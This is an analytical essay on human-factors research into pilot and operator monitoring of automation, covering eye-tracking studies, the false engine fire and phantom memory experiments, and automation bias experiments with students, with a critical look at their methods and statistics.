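Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to study cockpit automation displays. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight, during which the experimenters sometimes made the mode annunciator show a false mode or put the automation into an unsuitable one. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report how many pilots looked at the mode and how many corrected it in one of these events.

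During cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, which holds altitude instead of starting the descent at the programmed point. To descend as planned, the aircraft has to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed vertical path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that VNAV PTH was active in time. Of the other 16, nine fixated on the wrong mode label but did not change the mode, and seven apparently never looked at the label during the critical period. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend expressed surprise and did not understand why.

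Eye tracking shows that nine of the 16 pilots who failed had looked at the evidence, but it does not show why they did nothing. A pilot might have looked at the annunciator without registering that it read ALT instead of PTH, or read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Only the first error resembles inattentional blindness. The researchers also tested what the pilots knew about each mode, because a pilot who doesn't know what VNAV ALT does could read it correctly and still be surprised.

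In a 2013 NASA experiment, ten two-pilot airline crews flew more than 230 approaches to Memphis in a simulator modelled on the Boeing 787. Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, found that, on average, the pilot at the controls looked at the annunciator every 9.5 seconds and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. Each look usually lasted less than two seconds.

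The pilots looked at the annunciator slightly less in the five seconds before and after a mode change than during the rest of the flight, so the changes evidently did not attract their eyes. A pilot who looked a few seconds later could read the new mode correctly without realising that it had changed, which would be change blindness.

### Traffic conflicts on the navigation display

The same NASA experiment included 27 flights in which another aircraft converged on the crew's path. The crews were approaching one of two closely spaced parallel runways and had been told to follow a particular aircraft at a set distance. Their navigation displays, which map the route and nearby traffic, also showed the intruder. Dill and Young classified 13 of the flights as apparent inattentional blindness because neither pilot remarked on the intruder while it was converging. In seven of these, the crew dealt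 with the conflict only below 450 feet, after the other aircraft had landed. In the other six, nobody mentioned it.

Dill and Young's flight-by-flight list has slightly different totals. It includes 28 flights, and in 12 of them the crew made no comment or commented only on seeing the aircraft on the runway. The misses were unevenly distributed.

| What the intruder did | Flights | No comment, or none until the aircraft was visible on the runway |
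|---|---|---|
| Converged slowly, as if following the guidance to the wrong runway | 11 | 5 |
| Converged early, as if its crew had programmed the wrong runway | 10 | 1 |
| Turned the wrong way and crossed directly in front | 7 | 6 |

A crew may notice traffic without mentioning it. According to the list, the pilots in the one silent flight with early convergence "determined it was safe to land", so they had probably noticed the traffic. Dill and Young also consider that crews may have taken some intruders for a normal part of the simulation, which could explain why so few remarked on the aircraft that crossed in front. Alternatively, a fast crossing may have given them less time to notice.

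The eye-tracking analysis found that the crews did look at the navigation display during conflicts. At least one pilot was looking at it for about 27% of the first 30 seconds of a conflict, or roughly eight seconds. Individual looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average, which Dill and Young consider long enough to detect a conflict. The crews used the display about as much as during the rest of the flight, and Dill and Young concluded that they were observing it without noticing the intruder.

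The recordings don't fully support that conclusion, because the analysis treated the navigation display as a single area and could not show whether a pilot looked at the intruder's symbol or at something else on the same screen. The crews had good reason to watch the aircraft they were following and could have spent all eight seconds on it, just as viewers in the laboratory attended to one set of shapes and ignored another. Dill and Young list attention to another part of the display as a likely explanation. Their averages also appear to combine crews that noticed the intruder with crews that didn't, so they don't show whether the two groups looked at the display differently.

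### Looking at the airspeed while it falls

Dill, Young and colleagues studied 11 airline crews in a second NASA experiment in 2016, reported in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*. They divided the main displays into smaller areas so they could tell a look at the mode annunciator from a look at the airspeed a few inches away.

In one scenario a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed late in the approach. The automation switched to modes meant for touchdown and held the engines at idle. The only signs were a small height reading and the new modes on the annunciator. Eight of the 11 pilots at the controls looked at the annunciator within five seconds, but in five flights the pilot monitoring went more than 18 seconds without looking at it. Several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation, and meanwhile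 made remarks such as "why is it doing that?"

The two pilots in one crew may have missed the annunciator change in different ways. The pilot at the controls glanced at the annunciator but apparently did not recognise the change, since neither pilot mentioned it on the audio recording. The pilot monitoring did not look at the annunciator until 35 seconds after the failure.

In two other scenarios, the autothrottle disconnected while the crew was busy with a new instruction from air traffic control. The displays showed the disconnection, but the experimenters had suppressed the usual warning tone. The airspeed then fell until someone intervened. Dill and colleagues counted how often each pilot looked at the airspeed indicator for more than a second. The table covers the five flights in which the crew flew a holding pattern and combines the two pilots' looks.

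| Duration of the speed loss | Speed lost | Looks at the airspeed | Average time per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 8.5 knots | 5 | One every 4.4 seconds |
| 50 seconds | 21.8 knots | 8 | One every 6.3 seconds |
| 79 seconds | 24.5 knots | 11 | One every 7.2 seconds |
| 108 seconds | 40.4 knots | 11 | One every 9.8 seconds |
| 118 seconds | 83.8 knots | 16 | One every 7.4 seconds |

The crew in the last row looked at the airspeed 16 times while the aircraft lost 84 knots. By the time the pilot monitoring said "watch your airspeed", the aircraft was close enough to a stall to briefly set off the stall warning. This is stronger evidence of looking without seeing than the traffic conflicts provide, because the recorded area contained only the airspeed and every counted look was long enough to read it. The pilots could still have read each value correctly but failed to compare it with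 earlier ones. Dill and colleagues leave both possibilities open, describing the cases as inattentional blindness or change blindness.

In the holding pattern, crews that looked at the airspeed more often generally recognized the problem sooner, although Dill and colleagues remark that more frequent looks did not necessarily lead to faster recognition. The crew that recovered in 22 seconds looked about twice as often as the crew that took 108. In the four flights of the other scenario, every crew looked about once every four or five seconds and stopped the loss within half a minute. Nine flights are too few to establish a pattern, and pilots who begin to suspect a problem will look more often. But these figures give no reason to think that how often pilots look is unimportant.

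### What a fixation can and cannot prove

Mumaw and Billman argue that eye tracking is useful but cannot measure awareness by itself. A pilot who responds correctly to a reading has usually fixated it, attended to it, become aware of what it shows, understood what that means for the aircraft and acted accordingly. An eye tracker records only the fixation, and even that is an estimate. In NASA's 2016 experiment, for example, the system could record a look at the head-up display as a look out of the window behind it. Looks at two small readings side by side could be confused in a similar way.

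Even when a pilot looks at the right reading, her attention may be elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots sometimes think about something else entirely while supposed to be monitoring. Close attention is tiring, and performance can decline within 15 minutes. A pilot may also have her eyes on a display while she works out a complicated instruction she is hearing over the radio.

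A pilot can attend to a reading and still not become aware of its value. Expectation alone can cause this, particularly in a routine check. A pilot who looks at the flap setting before takeoff to confirm that the flaps are extended may not notice that they aren't. She has looked in the right place for the right reason, so her error is much more like missing a normal engine temperature after a fire message than like missing the gorilla in the inattentional blindness experiment.

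The lack of a fixation is also imperfect evidence that a pilot missed something. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots pick up useful information at the edge of their vision, such as how quickly a moving airspeed or altitude scale is changing, or what the other pilot's hands are doing. Pilots often then look directly at what they noticed, and the eye tracker records that look but not the peripheral glimpse that prompted it.

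Pilots can also notice information without understanding it. A pilot can read VNAV ALT aloud and still expect the aircraft to descend. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend testing what pilots know about a system as well as tracking where they look. They also recommend recording what pilots say to each other, or asking them during the flight to call out anything they don't expect.

*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), which used eye tracking in Boeing 737 cockpits, raises the possibility that apparently inadequate monitoring sometimes results from two pilots monitoring in parallel. If both tend to look at the same instrument at the same moment, each may look often while the rest of the panel goes unwatched. Adding their looks together, as in the table of airspeed losses, would then exaggerate how often the crew checked.

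Gaze is a better guide to a pilot's task than to what the pilot has understood. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a computer model that used eye movements to identify which member of a two-person crew was flying and which was monitoring. It was right 97% of the time, mostly because of how often and how long each person looked at the task of keeping the aircraft on track. An automated assistant might use such a model to detect that a pilot has become absorbed in the controls and take over the radio. That doesn't mean the assistant could also tell whether the pilot had understood the airspeed.

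### Failing to act and failing to see

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best single measure of awareness. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has almost certainly seen the wrong mode and understood it. Mumaw and Billman would still check the earlier steps, since a pilot may do the right thing without fully understanding why.

Leaving VNAV ALT active does not prove that a pilot missed or misunderstood it, because she may have understood it and decided to deal with it later.

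In NASA's traffic conflicts, some crews saw the other aircraft and continued the approach. One crew detected the intruder late and decided it was safe to land. Another detected the crossing aircraft at the start and received clearance to land from the tower. Dill and Young listened to what the crews said, so they could tell that both had seen the other aircraft and judged, rightly or wrongly, that they could continue. If they had counted only the crews that abandoned the approach, they would have grouped these two with the crews that never mentioned the intruder.

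## The false engine fire experiments and the phantom memory finding

In simulator experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers gave pilots automated advice to shut down an engine that was better left running. The first experiment examined how crews responded to the advice. In the next, pilots also explained their decisions afterwards, and many described signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The researchers then tested whether the same thing happened in two-person crews.

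### Electronic checklists and two damaged engines

Airline crews use checklists for most procedures, and investigators had cited improper checklist use as a factor in several accidents in the years before the first experiment. An electronic checklist can help by keeping track of skipped items, but Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that it could also create new problems. They simulated an engine-shutdown emergency and compared crews who had a paper checklist with crews who had one of two electronic designs. They also compared working from a checklist with working from memory.

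Degani and Palmer (1991) probably describe the same simulation in *Electronic checklists*, since theirs included the same three kinds of checklist. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs in a NASA simulator. One electronic design required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand. In the other, the computer sensed when an item was complete and marked it off, so a pilot could get through the list with less attention to the systems.

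Mosier's chapter *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids* presents the emergency as a scenario and credits it to the 1992 experiment. A two-engine airliner is taking off from San Francisco, where someone has reported birds near the end of the runway. As it begins to climb, the crew sees the following:

| | Left engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Fire handle lights briefly, then goes out; "ENGINE FIRE" message appears | None |
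| Electronic checklist | Opens automatically at the fire procedure, which includes shutdown | Nothing |
| Engine readings | Worsen for a few moments, then recover | Worsen rapidly |

A crew that follows the electronic checklist shuts down the recovering engine and has to return to the airport on the failing one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

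Some later accounts say the checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. In Mosier's version, the checklist referred to the engine whose fire handle had lit up, and that engine had shown signs of damage. The other engine was damaged too, so the crew had to choose which one to keep. To choose well, they had to compare two sets of readings as they changed, which is harder than noticing that a steady, normal temperature does not support a fire message.

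The percentages may also come from very few crews. If the twelve crews in Degani and Palmer's simulation were divided evenly among the three checklists, each group had four crews, and the comparison was between three shutdowns in one group and one in another. Four shutdowns can be distributed among eight crews in 70 ways, and 34 of these put at least three shutdowns in the same group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time.

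Mosier and colleagues concluded that making procedures more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. They thought this could happen when crews carry out steps from memory or when they rely on a checklist for a system's state instead of examining the system itself. The shutdowns fit this explanation but do not establish it. A crew could have read the right engine's worsening figures correctly and still judged a possible fire on the left to be the greater danger. The choice was evidently difficult for the paper group too, since a quarter of them also shut down an engine.

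### A false message about a healthy engine

The next experiment, which Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, presented a simpler conflict. Professional glass-cockpit pilots each flew alone in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the work of flying. The flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and Aviation Today describes the simulator's displays as very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400.

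The researchers designed the experiment to study automation bias. They also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference to their behavior. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had outlined an accountability experiment with commercial pilots and a parallel one with students. The experiment with pilots appears to be the same one published two years later, so it should not count as separate confirmation of the results.

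During the flights, the automation sometimes failed without any alert, and pilots could discover the failure only by checking other information. They missed 55% of these failures, and these misses are called omission errors. In the studies Hooey and colleagues analysed, pilots missed 41% of instrument-panel events. The higher rate here is unsurprising, since nothing prompted the pilots to look.

The researchers tested for commission errors with a false engine fire. An EICAS message indicated a fire, but the engine was healthy and the indications that would have confirmed a fire were absent. While the pilots were preparing for the flights, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, which they could have used to check the message.

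Every pilot shut the engine down, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation research. Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" of them did. But the same pilots answered afterwards that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Their answers would have been consistent with their actions if something besides the message had indicated a fire. Of the pilots, 67% reported at least one supporting cue that the simulator had not presented. Mosier later called this the phantom memory phenomenon and wrote that the pilots used these recollections to justify the shutdown.

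Accounts of the experiment refer to "expected cues" and "several indicators" without naming them. This ambiguity is important because some false memories conflict more directly with what the instruments showed. A pilot who wrongly remembers a fire bell has added a missing part of the alert, which requires only that she failed to notice the silence or forgot it. If she wrongly remembers a high exhaust temperature, she has replaced a normal number that was on display at the time. That would be much closer to the contradiction that a cross-check is supposed to catch.

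### How much the 67% can support

The published accounts give the 67% figure without the number of pilots who answered. If fewer than 40 answered, their number must be a multiple of three, because only a share of exactly two-thirds, such as 8 of 12 or 16 of 24, rounds to 67% in a group that small.

The uncertainty depends on the size of the group. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *n* pilots answered and a share *p* reported a false cue, the 95% interval is:

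[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The table shows the formula's results for four possible group sizes. The last column gives the lower end of the interval for the shutdowns, where *p* is 100%.

| Pilots who answered | Reported a false cue | 95% interval for false reports | Lowest compatible shutdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 39% to 86% | 76% |
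| 18 | 12 | 44% to 84% | 82% |
| 24 | 16 | 47% to 82% | 86% |
| 30 | 20 | 49% to 81% | 89% |

With any of these group sizes, the true rate could be just below half, so the result would not establish that most pilots make such reports. But even with only 12 pilots, the lower end of the interval is 39%, so such reports would be far from rare. Similarly, although every pilot in the experiment shut down the engine, one in ten or even one in five in the wider population might have left it running. The intervals also assume that the volunteers were a random sample of glass-cockpit pilots facing this particular event, and they do not account for any bias from a misleading question.

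The way the researchers questioned the pilots could have greatly affected the results. According to Mosier and colleagues, the false memories emerged when pilots described how they had made their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey refer to an interview, and Aviation Today to a questionnaire. A pilot asked in an interview "Why did you shut down the engine?" would have had to come up with the cue herself, while one given a questionnaire that listed the five indicators and asked which had been present would only have had to agree to one.

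A list also gives each pilot several chances to make a mistake. Suppose all the pilots answered yes or no about five absent cues, and each answer had the same independent probability *q* of being a false yes. The chance that a pilot would give at least one false yes, and so count as a case of phantom memory, would be 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. This equals 67% when *q* is only about 20%.

Some false answers of this kind are normal, as the 7.3% false alarm rate in Nartker and colleagues' largest experiment shows. If people answered five independent questions with that error rate, 32% would give at least one false yes. The experiment tested online volunteers on coloured shapes, not pilots on engine indications, so 32% is only a rough guide to how many people might give a false yes out of carelessness and eagerness to please. It is well below 67%, but close to the bottom of the range for a group of 12.

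The finding would be more impressive if the question was open-ended, since few people volunteer a specific false detail through carelessness. Under either method, it would have helped to include a control question about an absent indication unrelated to fire, such as a cabin pressure warning. If pilots had reported that warning nearly as often as the fire cues, the 67% would be weak evidence about engine fires or automation. If they had reported only signs of fire, the false reports would clearly depend on what the pilots believed had happened.

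### Two-person crews

An airliner normally has two pilots, and the second might notice that the engine readings are normal or correct a false account of them. Mosier and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 1998 and 2001 that compared people working alone with people working in pairs. Professional pilots took part in one experiment and students in another. Automation bias persisted in the crews, and so did phantom memory after the false engine fire.

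Mosier gives no percentage for the crews' false reports, and any figure would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted pilots or crews. If each pilot independently has a two-in-three chance of making a false report, at least one pilot will do so in 89% of crews. A crew rate of 89% would therefore mean that individual pilots did no worse than before, while a crew rate of 67% would mean that the rate per pilot had fallen to 42%.

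The two pilots' answers are unlikely to be independent. They saw the same displays, made the decision together and could talk about it before anyone questioned them. If the captain remarks that the temperature was high, the first officer may later report a high temperature too, and both reports would then come from a single error. To find out whether each pilot misremembered independently, the researchers would have to question them separately before they had discussed the event.

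The crew experiment shows that phantom memory was not limited to pilots who had to fly, diagnose the problem and decide alone. It is weaker evidence that the effect would appear in other emergencies or with other methods of questioning, because mostly the same researchers ran both experiments and used a false engine fire in each.

### Why training may explain the shutdown

The pilots may have shut down the engine because their training required it. B777 Wiki's *FIRE ENG L, R*, an unofficial copy of a Boeing 777 procedure, lists five steps that a crew performs from memory after an engine fire message in flight. They switch off the autothrottle for that engine, bring its thrust lever to idle, cut off its fuel, pull its fire switch and, if the message is showing, rotate the switch.

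None of these steps requires the crew to check the exhaust temperature or engine speed. The fire message is the only indication that affects what they do, and they have already cut off the fuel by the time it does. The pilots in the 1998 experiment flew with displays like the 747-400's, though their procedures may have differed in detail. If their training was similar, they could shut down the engine correctly without checking the message against any other indication.

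Performing steps from memory may also make pilots hurry. Participants in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* indicated that having to act from memory implies urgency. The paper also cites studies in which people under stress used less information in their decisions and were worse at considering alternatives. Mosier and colleagues had similarly warned in 1992 that working from memory could discourage crews from gathering information.

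Pilots have good reason to hurry when a fire is real. An American Airlines MD-82 had an engine fire while climbing out of St. Louis in 2007, and the crew interrupted the checklist several times for other tasks. Investigators attributed the failures that followed in other systems partly to the crew's delay in critical steps such as shutting off the fuel, according to a 2017 report for NASA by Mosier and colleagues. A pilot who waits for more evidence of a fire risks delaying the same steps.

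The simulator may have made a quick shutdown even more likely. A part-task simulator leaves out much of what a pilot would feel, hear or smell in an aircraft, so pilots may have taken the message as the experimenters' way of presenting a fire and discounted the missing signs. They also knew that losing an engine would harm nobody. Both points would make it harder to call the shutdown an error of judgment, although the reminder about five other indicators gave the pilots some reason to expect a real fire to show up on those too.

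Training does not explain the false cues as easily. A pilot who shuts down an engine because the procedure requires it does not need to cite a high temperature or a lit fire handle to justify her decision. Yet most of the pilots reported supporting evidence, and when they answered the general question, they set a stricter standard than a procedure like the 777's does. They may have set this standard partly because the researchers had reminded them of the other indicators, which would have made the careful answer obvious.

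If 67% of the pilots reported at least one false cue, about a third reported none, and they shut down the engine too. So pilots didn't need to believe there was a second sign of fire to shut down the engine, unless some of this third believed it and didn't mention it. Some of them may have acted on the message alone, while others may have seen the normal readings and trusted the fire detector more. The other two-thirds' false reports might have come from a misperception that influenced their decision, but the shutdowns aren't evidence of this, because pilots who reported no false cue shut down the engine equally often.

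### What the experiments could not compare

Every pilot shut down the engine, so there were no pilots to compare them with who had seen the same message and left it running. If half had left it running and reported as many false cues as the rest, the need to justify a shutdown could not be the main cause of the false reports, and the message or the briefing on other indicators would be a more likely one. If only the pilots who shut it down had reported false cues, the reports would clearly be connected with the decision. Even then, the pilots might have misread something and acted on it, or acted first and misremembered afterwards.

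A comparison with a real fire would also have been useful. Some pilots could have received the same message with a high exhaust temperature and a lit fire handle, then answered the same questions. If many of them omitted signs that were present or reported signs that were not, the false reports after the false alarm would look like one result of generally poor recall of engine indications after an emergency. If they described the real fire accurately, the false message would seem to have had a more specific effect.

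The pilots answered only after the event, so their reports can't show whether they misread a gauge at the time or supplied the false reading later. The term "phantom memory" suggests the later error, but either error could produce the same reports.

The researchers did not track the pilots' eye movements in the 1998 experiment, so they could not tell how many had looked for confirmation. Eye tracking could have largely ruled out a misreading for any pilot who reported a high exhaust temperature without ever looking directly at the gauge.

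In the crew experiments, the pilots' conversation could have served a similar purpose. If a pilot calls out a rising temperature while the gauge shows a normal one, and the crew has not yet cut off the fuel, the error occurred before both the decision and any interview. If the pilots discuss only the message, and one first mentions the temperature at the debriefing, the error more likely arose later, although people do not say aloud everything they notice.

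## Simulated control tasks that record what operators checked and recalled

The engine fire experiments could not show whether pilots had looked at the normal readings before they shut the engine down. Psychologists have studied the same problem in simpler simulations where students supervise an automated system. The students are not pilots and nobody can get hurt, but researchers can test enough of them to compare groups. Some of these simulations also record which readings each student opened before accepting the automation's advice.

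### Following an aid when the gauges disagree

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 undergraduates a flight task run on NASA software. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

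Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid, which only some students had, failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for six others, such as an instruction to respond to a gauge that was not in its red zone. The table shows the average results.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Followed, out of 6 wrong directives | 3.92 | No directives |
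| Correct, out of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Ordinary lapses from watching gauges for an hour therefore do not account for all the omission errors. Commission errors were even more common. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, only one followed none of the six wrong directives, and nine followed all of them.

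The unaided students' 97% success on the six unannounced events is partly due to lenient scoring, which counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the right button counted, the unaided students scored 82%. But Skitka scored both groups the same way, so the lenient scoring does not explain the large difference between them.

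The aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was 82%, so a general overestimate of its accuracy does not explain their errors either. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), but they may have thought so because they had caught more of the mistakes. Following wrong directives was more strongly correlated (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. Since the students answered these questions after the task, some may have been explaining their performance to themselves.

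Skitka found similar errors in a later experiment with 144 students. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. Working in pairs made no significant difference.

In both experiments, the computer recorded only the students' responses, so neither experiment could show whether students who followed a wrong directive had looked at the gauge.

### Choosing between a computer and a gauge

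Skitka next tested whether people would still favour a computer if they could not overlook contrary gauge readings. Participants read a scenario that stated both the computer's advice and the gauge readings, then chose what to do. They should still favour the computer if people discount gauges that contradict it, but not if people usually go wrong because they don't look for other information.

Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer advised them to turn off engine 1 because it was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices between the engines. Across these choices, Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and the distance to the nearest airport.

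Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group followed each source about equally often. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable, wherever the airport was. There were some differences between individuals. The most common scores were −0.33 and 0.33, meaning that a student followed the computer in 6 or 12 of the 18 choices.

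In two more scenarios, one source recommended action and the other gave no reason to act. Sixty-nine students imagined a car whose computer warned that there was no oil pressure while the gauges looked normal, or the reverse. Another 61 imagined a similar disagreement about an overheating nuclear reactor. Again, neither group favoured the computer overall; the averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

But the students tended to favour whichever source recommended action. In the reactor scenario, they chose to shut down about 68% of the time when the computer advised it and 69% when the gauges indicated it. This tendency was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

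A preference for action could also lead to commission errors, because automated messages usually call for action and normal readings don't. A pilot who sees both a fire message and a normal temperature might shut down the engine because ignoring a real fire seems worse than losing a healthy engine. She could do this even if she trusts the computer no more than the gauge.

Skitka concluded that commission errors result mainly from a failure to seek other information. The scenarios support this only indirectly. The students had no other tasks, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which a pilot seldom does. People who weigh the evidence sensibly on paper might still discount a gauge when they are busy and an alarm is sounding. The scenarios also could not show how often people overlook a reading, because the text gave them every reading.

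### A simulation that records each check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), at the Berlin Institute of Technology, used a task that records whether people check. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks.

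A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected part by hand. If she orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and she has to keep controlling the part by hand until she finds the right one. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

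An automated aid diagnoses the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each is hidden until she clicks on it and then stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings, usually two to four, would confirm or contradict each diagnosis. For the hardest faults, the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. The log of clicks therefore shows whether each check was complete.

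Clicking to open a reading is in one respect better evidence of checking than an eye fixation, because people seldom open a particular reading by accident. But the researchers did not track participants' eyes, so they could not be certain that participants looked at the readings they opened.

### Complete checks that failed

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on the faults. Three groups of 14 then worked with different versions of the aid. One version only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the whole procedure once the operator agreed. A fourth group had no aid.

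The researchers told participants who had an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check each of its diagnoses. The aid then made 18 correct diagnoses in a row over about two hours. During this time, participants opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed for a complete check, so most were following the instruction closely.

When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using it accepted the mistake. Six of them had the simplest version, seven the intermediate one and five the most automated, which was not a significant difference. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too hard for people with this training to diagnose.

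Seven of the 18 had not opened every reading they needed. The other 11 had opened them all and still accepted a diagnosis that those readings contradicted. In earlier Berlin experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, but few of those who completed their checks accepted one.

To find out why complete checks had failed, Manzey and colleagues compared how long people spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, people who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long per reading as people who would catch the mistake. When the aid was wrong, the people who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading, while the others spent no longer than before.

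An operator who notices that a reading contradicts the aid's diagnosis will probably stop to think, as the people who caught the mistake seem to have done. This should slow her down even if she finally sides with the aid. Manzey and colleagues therefore inferred that many of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not noticed a conflict. They had kept opening the readings, as their training required, but had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness.

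Viewing time is only indirect evidence for this. Someone who trusts the aid enough could notice a low flow rate and quickly dismiss it. The researchers' time comparison also included everyone who accepted the wrong diagnosis, even the seven with incomplete checks, although it was supposed to explain the behaviour of only the other 11.

Participants may instead have noticed the unusual value but taken it as a sign of the fault that the aid had named. Manzey and colleagues think this unlikely, because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. The unaided group's success partly supports this view, since it shows that trained people could understand the readings. But that group had no suggested diagnosis in mind, so its success doesn't show that trained people would still understand the readings after an aid had given them the wrong answer.

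### Asking people what they had just seen

Manzey and colleagues accepted that the first experiment was not conclusive. In a second experiment, they waited until participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then immediately asked them what they had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

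The 88 participants, again engineering students, used the most automated version of the aid. It gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. Half had seen it fail at the start, which made them less likely to accept the later mistake. All expected five half-hour blocks, so they could not tell when the session would really end.

As soon as a participant decided whether to accept the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers used a questionnaire to ask her what the aid had diagnosed, which readings she had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another. They compared her answers with the log. Eleven people had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

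| What the log and the questionnaire showed | People |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all, but could not correctly recall what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened them all and correctly recalled the contradiction | 1 |

Of the four people whose recall was faulty, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The standard level is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings were related, despite having opened both, according to the log. The one person who recalled the contradiction could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

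Recall was much better among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Only four of them could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with four of the other five. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If the eight people with poor recall had been distributed at random among all 82, at least four would have been in the group of five only about once in 5,000 times.

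The difference still doesn't show that failing to see the readings caused the errors. Poor recall may have been partly a result of accepting the diagnosis. People who noticed that a reading contradicted the aid had more reason to think about it than those who noticed no conflict or quickly dismissed it, and thinking about it would have helped them remember it.

The group is also too small to show how common this kind of error is. For four out of five, the 95% Wilson interval is 38% to 96%. A few more people who checked everything and remembered it correctly could have changed the estimate considerably.

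The three reports of a standard nitrogen flow resemble the phantom cues that 67% of the pilots reported after the false engine fire. They are clearer in one way, because the log shows that these people had opened the reading they misreported. They also answered the questionnaire straight after the decision, so they had little time to forget the reading and none to discuss it.

Yet, as with the pilots' reports, it's impossible to tell from the answers whether participants misread the value or filled it in afterwards. They may have remembered nothing about the flow and guessed "standard" because it seemed safest. The researchers could test for guessing with a wrong diagnosis that implies an unusually high flow. Participants who guessed would still tend to answer "standard", while those influenced by the diagnosis would tend to report a high flow.

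### Not checking, inattentive checking and discounting

Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make commission errors in three ways. They may not open the readings that would contradict the automation, they may open them without paying attention to what they show, or they may understand the contradiction and discount it. Skitka had considered only the first and third.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation research, as Manzey and colleagues describe it, attributes complacency and most kinds of automation bias to automation's effects on attention. This looser description would fit ten of the 11 errors in the second experiment, but six of those ten people had left at least one necessary reading unopened. Only the other four errors are evidence of looking without seeing, and that evidence comes from what people could recall.

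Discounting may also be more common than one case in 11, because a person in this experiment counted as discounting only if they opened every necessary reading and then recalled the contradiction correctly. Someone who saw one contradictory reading, decided to trust the aid and stopped checking would have counted as not checking.

The Berlin researchers explain how attention might decline through a feedback loop. Each correct diagnosis by the aid increases the operator's trust, so she checks it less carefully. Since the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, which encourages her to check even less. A failure reduces her trust and makes her check more carefully.

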